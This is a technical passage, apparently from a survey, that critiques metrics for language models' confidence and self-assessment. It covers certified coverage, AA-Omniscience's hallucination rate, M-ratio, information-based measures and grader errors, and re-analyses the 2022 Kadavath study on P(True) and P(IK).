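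Subtracting the lowest possible AUGRC doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy either. It leaves 0.036 for the small model and 0.029 for the large one, because the remainder includes the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. Dividing the remainder by that factor gives 1 − AUROC, which depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks.

### Certified coverage

An error rate measured on a few hundred tasks may be too low by chance, so Shen required statistical evidence before allowing a model to answer without human review. The method starts with 200 graded questions. For each confidence threshold, it counts the questions that meet it and the errors among them, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate. This limit is the highest rate at which so few errors would still be reasonably likely. The method makes the limit for each threshold stricter because, with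 several to choose from, it could pick one that did well by luck. It then chooses the lowest threshold whose limit is no higher than the error rate the user will accept. If none qualifies, the model defers every question to a person.

The guarantee has 95% confidence, provided that later questions come from the same source as the first 200. With an error budget of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test passed:

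| Model and test | Accuracy on all questions | Certified coverage | Error rate on questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 87.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The 99.8% figure is almost no evidence of how well Qwen2.5-14B assesses itself. The model got 8.2% of all the science questions wrong, so it would have stayed well under a 20% error limit even if it had answered every one. Declining a few questions lowered its error rate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

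On TruthfulQA, the same model had to decline some questions because its overall error rate of 21.5% was over the limit. It answered 43.6% of the questions and got 14.2% of those wrong. These figures imply an error rate of about 27% on the questions it declined. Its confidence was therefore informative but imprecise, since it would have answered nearly three quarters of the declined questions correctly.

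High accuracy doesn't guarantee a certificate. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, more than Qwen2.5-7B, but received no certificate. This may be due to chance. With ten possible thresholds, a model can qualify to answer every question only if it makes at most 25 errors on the 200 questions. A model with Gemma's accuracy would typically make about 22 errors and has roughly a one in five chance of making more than 25.

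No model passed with an error budget of 10%. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate on the science questions was below that limit, but 200 questions were too few to certify it. Even with a single threshold fixed in advance, a model could make at most 12 errors and still pass, and Qwen2.5-14B would typically make about 16. Certified coverage thus depends on accuracy, discrimination and sample size, and any of these can determine the result of a comparison between models.

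The thresholds also failed to carry over to a harder test. Shen used the science questions to choose thresholds for five models, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### The cost of errors and of declining

Whether a model should decline a task depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with declining. Minderer and colleagues compared two image classifiers from the same family, assigning a fixed penalty for abstaining and a higher one for a wrong answer. The larger classifier's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the smaller one was better calibrated, with an ECE 0.009 lower. The larger classifier had the lower overall penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%, whatever the ratio between the two penalties, and the other families in the study gave the same result. They conclude that in this situation one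 should choose the most accurate model and ignore differences in calibration, though they add that real penalties are more complex.

The comparison's design gave calibration little chance to affect the result. At a given abstention rate, both classifiers incur the same penalty for abstaining, so the one with the lower total penalty is the one that makes fewer errors on the pictures it classifies. Those errors depend on accuracy and on how the classifier ranks pictures by confidence, and recalibrating with a strictly increasing rule changes neither.

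Calibration matters when the decision to decline a task depends on the model's stated probability of success. Suppose declining a task costs $1 and failing costs $5. Attempting a task is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 20%. The small model in the running example would attempt the easy tasks and decline the rest, for a total cost of $250. If it stated 99%, 95% and 90% for the three groups instead of 90%, 50% and 10%, its ranking and AURC would stay the same, but it would attempt every task, for a total cost of $750. Barkan and colleagues tested language models on a similar decision, whether to accept or decline contracts.

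The value of a model's self-assessment also depends on costs. For each model, the table compares the cost of using its calibrated confidence to decide which tasks to attempt with the cost of the cheaper blanket policy, either attempting all 300 tasks or declining them all. Declining a task always costs $1.

| Cost of a failure | Small model, blanket policy | Small model, using confidence | Large model, blanket policy | Large model, using confidence |
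|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $300 | $220 | $84 | $84 |
| $5 | $300 | $250 | $210 | $160 |
| $20 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $240 |

When failures are cheap, only the small model benefits from self-assessment, because the large model should attempt every task. The large model is the only one to benefit when failures are expensive, because even the small model's easy tasks are then too risky to attempt. If a failure costs $5, self-assessment saves $50 with either model. The large model never costs more overall, but its self-assessment can save more or less than the small model's, depending on costs unrelated to either model.

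### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

Some benchmarks let the model decide when to decline, so they measure only one point on the risk–coverage curve. A prominent example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis. The original set, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells each model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

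The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This differs from selective risk, which divides by the number of questions the model attempted, and the two can rank models in opposite orders. The first three columns below come from Jackson and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

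| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku declined many more questions than the other two models and had by far the lowest hallucination rate. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than they were.

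The denominator of the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model doesn't answer correctly, shrinks as accuracy rises. It was 84% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 61% for GPT-5. Artificial Analysis has since released a newer version of the test, without questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists an accuracy of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, so the denominator is 21%. The model's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong and its hallucination rate is about 57%. That is more than twice Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate on the original test, although Claude Fable 5.2 got about half as large a share of the questions wrong.

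The denominator also changes as models learn more. Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 300 wrong and declines 300, so its rate is 300 out of 600, or 50%. If its successor learns the answers to the 300 it declined and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 100%. If the successor instead learns the answers to the 300 it got wrong, the rate falls to zero.

The rate also depends on how sure a model has to be before it answers. The two models in the running example show how much:

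| Tasks declined | Small model's hallucination rate | Large model's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Hard | 38% | 11% |
| Medium and hard | 5% | 1% |

Each model's confidence is the same in every row, and only its willingness to guess differs. The comparison would be unfair even if both models followed the same rule. Suppose both were perfectly calibrated and answered whenever they were at least 60% confident. The small model would attempt only the easy tasks and have a rate of 5%, while the large model would attempt everything and have a rate of 100%.

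AA-Omniscience doesn't set such a rule, since "confident" could mean 50% or 95%. The net score implies a threshold of 50%, because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. But a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on one version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%, most likely because it rarely attempts an answer.

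The large differences among leading models in late 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, while the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply about 57%. This gap matters to users who want a model that declines questions it can't answer, but it doesn't show that Claude Fable 5.2 is worse at identifying its doubtful answers. It may identify them and give them anyway.

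The hallucination rate is more informative when accuracy stays the same. Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower. The rate's denominator is nearly the same for both models, so the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by about 17 percentage points.

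Gemini 3.1 Pro must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, unless it had also learned many new facts. Gemini 3 Pro answered at most 44% of the questions wrongly, so a fall of 17 points in that share removes at least 38% of its wrong answers. If the new model had declined more questions at random, it would have lost the same share of its correct answers, and accuracy would have fallen from 56% to about 35%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a similar change at OpenAI, where the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy.

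These results are evidence that the newer models can identify many of their likely mistakes, but they don't show that the older models couldn't. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence may have been equally informative, with the model just more inclined to guess. A single error rate can't distinguish that from a lack of self-knowledge. Asking both models for a probability on every question, including those they would decline, would help separate these explanations.

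## Measures of self-monitoring relative to ability

Someone who guesses every answer can't tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, however good they are at judging themselves. Psychologists therefore distinguish metacognitive sensitivity, their term for discrimination, from metacognitive efficiency, which Fleming and Lau define as sensitivity at a given level of task performance. A measure of efficiency that worked for language models would let researchers compare self-assessment in small and large models even when their accuracies differ. The most widely used measure, M-ratio, works fairly well on tasks with two possible answers, but most tests of language models don't have that format.

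### Ability and confidence in a two-choice task

M-ratio comes from signal detection theory, a model of how an observer chooses between two possibilities. Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In the model, each sentence produces an internal signal, a number that tends to be higher for positive sentences. The signals for positive and negative sentences form two bell curves of equal width. The observer answers "positive" whenever the signal is above a threshold.

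The observer's ability, *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the answers:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the observer calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that the observer calls positive. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. With rates of 84% and 16%, *d*′ is 2. If the same observer lowers the threshold, the rates might rise to 93% and 31%. Accuracy then falls from 84% to 81%, but *d*′ is still 2.

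The signal also limits how informative confidence can be. The farther the signal is from the threshold, the stronger the evidence for the answer, and an answer based on a signal close to the threshold is barely better than a coin toss. An ideal observer bases confidence on the same signal that produced the answer. The table shows results for ideal observers at three levels of ability, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, a threshold halfway between the curves, and a continuous confidence scale.

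| *d*′ | Accuracy | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 1 |

All three observers use all the evidence they have, but AUROC rises with ability. To correct for this, the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-*d*′ in 2012. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to give each confidence rating to right and wrong answers as often as the actual observer did. M-ratio is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′.

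If *d*′ is 2 and meta-*d*′ is 1.4, M-ratio is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this to mean that the observer loses 30% of the available evidence when judging confidence. M-ratio can exceed 1, for example if a person notices just after answering that they pressed the wrong button.

### Three language models on two-choice tasks

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether each of 20,000 sentences or phrases was positive or negative, whether each of 10,000 sentences came from speech or writing, and whether each of 10,000 sentences was missing a "the". They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

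| Task | Model | *d*′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

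DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on the first task to 0.57 on the third, but its M-ratio stayed about the same. Judged by M-ratio, its confidence was as good as before relative to its ability, and its AUROC fell because the third task was harder for it. Results can also rank differently on the two measures, as when DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on the second.

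Ties in the confidence ratings, as well as lower ability, contributed to the drop in AUROC. The models used the full confidence scale only on the first task, so there were more ties on the other two. With a continuous scale, an ideal observer with DeepSeek's meta-*d*′ of 0.89 on the third task would have an AUROC of about 0.64. M-ratio is less sensitive to such ties because the fit accounts for how often the model used each rating.

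GPT-5's *d*′ on the missing-word task was more than twice that of the other two models, but its M-ratio was only 0.12 to 0.13 higher. Servajean and Servajean couldn't rule out that the difference in M-ratio was too small to matter in practice. GPT-5 therefore wasn't clearly better at monitoring itself relative to its ability, though the comparison involves only three models from different developers.

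### How independent of ability M-ratio is

In studies of humans, M-ratio removes most, but not all, of the effect of ability. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on data from two-choice perception experiments. From the hardest to the easiest tasks, AUROC rose by 2.29 standard deviations on average, while M-ratio fell by 0.18. M-ratio also depended somewhat on how freely people used high confidence ratings. When Rahnev recoded the same ratings to be higher overall, M-ratio rose by 0.27 standard deviations.

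*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) found a similar trend in a database of 6,912 people. M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each unit of *d*′. If this slope held for language models, a rise in *d*′ from 1 to 3 would lower M-ratio by 0.16, as large as many of the differences in the table above. A larger model could therefore appear slightly less efficient only because it was better at the task.

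M-ratio is also unstable when ability is low, because it divides by *d*′, which is then small. Even among people with at least 400 trials and a *d*′ above 0.5, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Rahnev recommends tasks with a *d*′ above 1.

Rahnev also recommends using a single level of difficulty, which is hard to do with language model benchmarks. Suppose an observer knows the answer on 38% of trials, guesses on the other 62%, and always knows when it is guessing. Accuracy is 69%, so *d*′ is 1, but AUROC is 0.78 instead of the ideal observer's 0.66. M-ratio is well above 1, although the observer can't tell correct guesses from incorrect ones. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) discusses this kind of observer as a reason for caution with any measure that uses *d*′ as its reference. Rahnev likewise warns against assuming that an M-ratio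 below 1 means a loss of information or that one above 1 means a gain.

### M-ratio on open-ended questions

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, applied M-ratio to open-ended factual questions, and later abandoned it. The first version of the paper tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is), for a total of 224,000 trials. The confidence measure was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. The main comparison used 5,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA at a single temperature:

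| Model | Accuracy | *d*′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.861 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.752 |

Cacioli reported that AUROC and M-ratio ranked the models in opposite orders, but the reversal was only partial. Mistral was first by AUROC and last by M-ratio, and Gemma was last by AUROC and tied for first by M-ratio, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct was third on both. Mistral's M-ratio was the only one whose 95% confidence interval excluded 1.

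To show that M-ratio was the better guide, Cacioli kept the most confident half of each model's answers. Gemma was right on 77.4% of these and Mistral on 70.7%. Gemma's accuracy on all its answers was 60.0% and Mistral's was 42.7%, so selecting by confidence added 17 percentage points for Gemma and 28 for Mistral. If each model had ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, Gemma would have reached 100% and Mistral 85.4%. Mistral therefore achieved about 66% of its possible gain and Gemma 44%. Gemma scored higher on the test because it knew more answers, an influence that M-ratio was meant to remove.

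A deeper problem was that *d*′ measures how well two kinds of stimulus are told apart, and an open-ended question doesn't present two kinds, so it has no ordinary hit rate or false-alarm rate. The first version treated right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus, and confidence above or below the median as the response. For Gemma, 64% of right answers and 28% of wrong ones had above-median confidence, which gives the *d*′ of 0.95 in the table.

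This *d*′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not how much the model knows. Mistral could therefore have the highest *d*′ and the lowest accuracy, and *d*′ and AUROC ranked the four models identically for the same reason. M-ratio thus divided one measure of discrimination by another. Mistral's low M-ratio may partly reflect the shape of its confidence distributions, which departed furthest from the assumption of equal-width curves.

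The results also changed with temperature. At 0.3 instead of 1.0, Gemma's M-ratio was 0.86, the lowest of the four, and Mistral's was 0.99.

M-ratio was also unstable in a second study. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 questions with its parameters stored at two levels of numerical precision. M-ratio on arts questions was the worst of four subjects at the lower precision (0.61) and the best at the higher precision (1.54). AUROC changed only from 0.710 to 0.680, and the subjects' ranking by AUROC stayed the same. Every *d*′ in this comparison was below 1, the range in which Rahnev advises against using M-ratio.

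### Information about correctness

Cacioli later concluded that M-ratio is not well defined for open-ended questions. The replacement measures how far knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Before the confidence is known, this uncertainty is the entropy of correctness, *H*, which is the logarithmic score's uncertainty term in bits. The information that confidence carries is *H* minus the average entropy that remains once the confidence is known. Dividing this by *H* gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes.

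Dayan, who proposed the measure for human data, gives the example of a person judging which way a faint pattern was tilted. The person was right on 855 of 998 trials, so *H* was 0.593 bits. They were right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence trials, so knowing their confidence reduces the average uncertainty to about 0.499 bits. Their confidence therefore provided 0.094 bits of information, which is 16% of the original uncertainty.

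This measure doesn't assume bell curves or require a two-choice task. It is resolution divided by uncertainty, calculated with the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. It therefore shares some weaknesses with the Brier version, such as ignoring whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. It also depends on ability. For the three ideal observers, whose *d*′ is 1, 2 and 3, confidence removes about 6%, 19% and 32% of the uncertainty, even though each observer uses all the evidence it has.

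The two calibrated models in the example with 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks show the opposite trend. Confidence removes 35% of the uncertainty for the small model and 15% for the large one, although both recognise the difficulty groups perfectly. Dividing by entropy adjusts for the total uncertainty, but not for how much of it a model could remove on these tasks.

Dayan also proposed dividing by the information that an ideal observer with the same *d*′ would have. This gives every ideal observer a score of 1, but it requires a meaningful *d*′, so it has the same problem as M-ratio on open-ended questions. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, objects that even Dayan's basic measure doesn't readily apply to tasks with more than two alternatives, and proposes a version that also uses which answer the person chose. Knowing the chosen answer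 helps in studying which alternatives people confuse, but it isn't needed to find out whether confidence predicts success, which requires only the confidence and whether each answer was right.

The first version of Cacioli's paper gives accuracy for each confidence quartile, which is enough to estimate the new measure. On TriviaQA, confidence removed about 31% of the uncertainty for Mistral, 27% for Llama-3-8B-Base, 26% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 13% for Gemma. This ranking is the same as the ranking by AUROC and the reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

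In the second version, Cacioli explained the match with AUROC by noting that normalisation changes little when models' accuracies give them similar entropies. The original TriviaQA figures fit this explanation. The accuracies, from 43% to 60%, all give entropies between 0.97 and 0.99 bits, and dividing by such similar numbers can't change the ranking much.

Normalisation can matter more when accuracies are low. On the study's other dataset, Natural Questions, the original accuracies ranged from about 10% to 28%, and the entropies from 0.48 to 0.86 bits. By the same estimate, confidence carried the most information for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 0.133 bits compared with 0.089 for Mistral. After division by entropy, Mistral's figure was slightly higher, at 18.4% compared with 17.6% for Llama.

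### When the grader is wrong

In the third version, from July 2026, Cacioli reported that the automatic grader had missed many correct answers. Correcting this removed the inverse relationship with accuracy. Cacioli also withdrew the explanation based on similar entropies, because the entropies now differed by 4.6% on one dataset and 23.3% on the other. The new measure still ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

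The original grader accepted an answer if it exactly matched one on a list, or if the two texts were at least 85% similar. This rule can easily reject a correct answer written as a full sentence. For example, "The painter was Edward Hopper" is only 62% similar to a listed answer of "Edward Hopper". The rule can also accept a wrong answer, since "Henry VII" and "Henry VIII" are 95% similar.

A grader that marks correct answers wrong lowers measured accuracy, but it can either raise or lower measured discrimination. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. It has high confidence in 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and low confidence in 40, of which 23 are right. The table shows what happens if the grader marks 15 of the correct answers wrong.

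| Correct answers missed | Measured accuracy | AUROC | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.78 | 22% |
| 15 with low confidence | 65% | 0.90 | 51% |
| 15 with high confidence | 65% | 0.57 | 1% |

If the grader marked mostly low-confidence correct answers wrong for some models, and few correct answers wrong for others, the affected models would seem less accurate but better at judging themselves. This could create a false inverse relationship between accuracy and self-assessment. If it marked high-confidence correct answers from small models wrong, those models would seem worse on both counts, and self-assessment would wrongly appear to improve with scale.

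Differences in writing style make such errors likely. *MUDDLE* (2026), a study of how well models answer questions about documents, warns that grading by overlapping text understates correctness, especially for models that write long answers, so it uses another language model as its main grader. A more lenient text rule, which accepts any reply containing the right answer, can overstate correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the example of "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which such a rule would mark correct when the answer is Hopper.

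*Not One Belief* also tried a language model as a grader, but the model fell short of the reliability threshold set in advance. In a separate check, two people labelled 300 answers and agreed on 253 of the 272 that both found clear. An overall agreement rate such as this 93% does not rule out the problem in the table. Researchers would also need to check whether the grader's errors are equally common for each model and at each confidence level.

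## The 2022 finding that larger models know what they know

In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared four language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. These were base models, trained only to continue text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. One developer trained all four the same way, so differences between developers can't explain the trends with size. The models are far weaker than those of 2026, but later papers still repeat the conclusion that larger models know more about what they know.

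### Probabilities on multiple-choice questions

The simplest measure used the probability a model gave to each lettered option of a multiple-choice question. Kadavath and colleagues took the highest of these as the model's confidence and computed ECE using ten bins with an equal number of answers in each. On BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, ECE fell with model size in almost all cases. It also fell when the prompt included a few solved examples.

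A model can have both low accuracy and a low ECE in this format. A model with no relevant knowledge could assign 25% to each of four options and be right a quarter of the time, which would give an ECE of zero. So the smaller models' probabilities did not fit their knowledge. But the trend alone is not enough to tell whether larger models gave more suitable probabilities or gave similar ones and answered more accurately.

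Calibration also depended on the format, and was worse when the model had to write out an option instead of its letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it. Models trained further on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, although temperature scaling with a single constant of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

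### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, on five open-ended tasks: trivia (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word in a story (Lambada), arithmetic, grade-school word problems (GSM8k) and short Python programs (HumanEval).

Without solved examples from the same task, P(True) was poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, the largest model gave almost every answer, right or wrong, a probability above 50% of being correct. Adding solved examples mainly improved calibration, not AUROC. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, but more on short answers than on long ones such as programs.

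To train P(IK), the measure taken before the model answers, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then trained the whole model, with an extra numerical output, to predict the label. P(IK) therefore estimates the share of attempts that will succeed.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the model had not been trained for this. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. But a high P(IK) doesn't always require knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could succeed about 75% of the time by choosing at random. A separate test with two models suggested that P(IK) depends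 mostly on how hard a question is in general, and to a small extent on the specific model.

The paper's claims about size rest on different scores:

| Claim about larger models | Score | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|
| Their multiple-choice and true/false probabilities are better calibrated | ECE | Fell in almost all cases |
| P(True) separates their right answers from their wrong ones better | AUROC | Rose |
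| P(True) is better overall | Brier score | Unpromising on three of five tasks |
| They improve faster at checking answers than at producing them | Accuracy among answers with P(True) above 50%, compared with overall accuracy | Gap grew |
| P(IK) trained on trivia carries over better to other tasks | AUROC | Generally rose |

### Where the scores disagree

On HumanEval, the Brier score for P(True) did not fall as models got larger. The small models' programs almost always failed, so a model could get a low Brier score by predicting failure every time. Arithmetic and GSM8k had the same problem. Calibration curves were no more informative on these tasks, because the small models looked calibrated only by giving almost every answer a probability near zero.

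The trend could also reverse when confidence was measured differently. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and measured their entropy, on the theory that a model's answers vary more when it doesn't know. On HumanEval, the AUROC of this measure fell as models grew. The larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked, so varied answers were no longer a good sign that a model didn't know.

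For P(IK), the paper reports both AUROC and Brier scores for the 52-billion model, after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks in the table:

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
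| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

When trained only on trivia, P(IK) distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems far better in arithmetic than in Python, but its Brier score was worse in arithmetic. This is partly because of the base rate, the share of problems the model could solve. If the model could solve half of the Python functions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with an AUROC of 0.687 would have a Brier score of about 0.22. The actual score was 0.164, so the share the model could solve was far from half, most likely well below.

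On arithmetic, the Brier score was poor for such a good ranking. A calibrated forecaster with an AUROC of 0.928 would score about 0.11 or lower, so much of the 0.194 comes from miscalibration. (Both estimates assume that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for questions the model can solve and one for the rest.)

Calibration and discrimination conflict most on Lambada. The Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving 50%. Since the uncertainty term can't exceed 0.25, the reliability term must be at least 0.18, which means that P(IK) was typically off by more than 40 percentage points. The model gave a low P(IK) to nearly every passage, including many that it could complete. Yet AUROC generally rose with size on arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions. Larger models were better at ranking questions they could answer above those they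 couldn't on unfamiliar tasks, but on Lambada the probabilities were unusable without recalibration.

Comparisons along a row are cleaner than comparisons down a column because the questions and the model's answers stay the same. Broader training cut the Brier score on Lambada by three quarters without changing accuracy. The score on GSM8k also improved, although neither training set included it.

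P(IK) was trained to predict the share of attempts that succeed, but the paper calculates these Brier scores against a yes-or-no label for whether more than half succeeded. If a model solves a question in 40% of attempts, a P(IK) of exactly 40% incurs a penalty of 0.16, while a P(IK) of zero incurs none. The score is therefore not strictly proper for success rates.

The researchers released no code for P(IK), but Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a simpler version on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They left each model unchanged and looked for a direction in its internal activations that separated the trivia questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Measured by AUROC, this predictor carried over to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and the signal was strongest in the 70-billion-parameter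 model. It did not carry over to the maths problems in GSM8k for any model. For factual questions, the results support the 2022 trend of better discrimination in larger models, although only one model had 70 billion parameters.

### Does checking improve faster than answering?

Kadavath and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on those it gave a P(True) above 50%. Accuracy was higher on the second group, and the gap grew with model size. They inferred that "verification improves faster than generation quality in this context".

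But the gap can grow even if verification doesn't improve at all. Suppose that models of every size endorse 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, the results are:

| Overall accuracy | Right answers endorsed | Wrong answers endorsed | Accuracy among endorsed answers | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 380 | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 160 | 320 | 33.3% | 13.3 |
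| 50% | 400 | 200 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 70% | 560 | 120 | 82.4% | 12.4 |
| 90% | 720 | 40 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

An endorsement is equally informative in every row. It always doubles the odds that an answer is right, for example from 1:1 to 2:1 at 50% accuracy, and its AUROC is always 0.70. If *t* is the share of right answers endorsed, *f* the share of wrong answers endorsed and *a* the overall accuracy, then

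gap = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*) / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

The gap is small at low accuracy because there are few right answers to find, and at high accuracy because there are few errors to remove. In this example it peaks at about 17 points, when accuracy is 41%. If a family of models went from 5% to 40% accuracy, its gap would nearly quadruple. The smallest models in the 2022 study almost always failed on code, so the larger ones started in the range where the gap grows with accuracy. A gap that kept growing well past 50% accuracy would be better evidence that larger models assess themselves better, since fixed endorsement rates would make it shrink there.

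*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a related pattern with a real verifier. When GPT-4o checked answers from progressively stronger models, the gains were high when the answers came from weak to medium-strength models.

The gap also depends on where a model's probabilities fall relative to 50%. Suppose a model gives all its right answers 80% and all its wrong ones 60%. Its ranking is perfect, so its AUROC is 1, but it endorses every answer, so the gap is zero. If solved examples in the prompt lowered both probabilities by 20 points, the model would endorse only its right answers. The gap would then be as large as possible, but AUROC would still be 1.

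Dividing the gap by the room for improvement, 1 − *a*, doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. With the fixed endorsement rates above, the result is *a* / (1 + *a*), which rises from 5% at 5% accuracy to 33% at 50% and 47% at 90%. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured a relative gap of this kind for base models on mathematics problems, calculating it for each question and then averaging. With some ways of checking answers, the relative gap rose steadily with training compute. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

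One of their results is harder to attribute to accuracy. For small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every method, even though the models solved some problems. The formula gives a positive gap only if a model endorses right answers more often than wrong ones. Accuracy can change the size of the gap but not its sign, so these small models were probably worse at checking their own answers.

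Even with a perfect measure of checking, it would be unclear what "faster" means. If AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 while accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, the two improvements share no common unit for comparison.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the gap

The paper gives two reasons to doubt that accuracy explains its trends. The first is that ECE and accuracy were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks. This rules out the simplest version of that explanation, in which a model has the same high confidence on every task, because ECE would then have been lowest on the tasks with the highest accuracy.

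However, the comparison is between tasks, and the claim about scale is about models. The two can come apart, as in this hypothetical example, where both models have the same confidence on each task:

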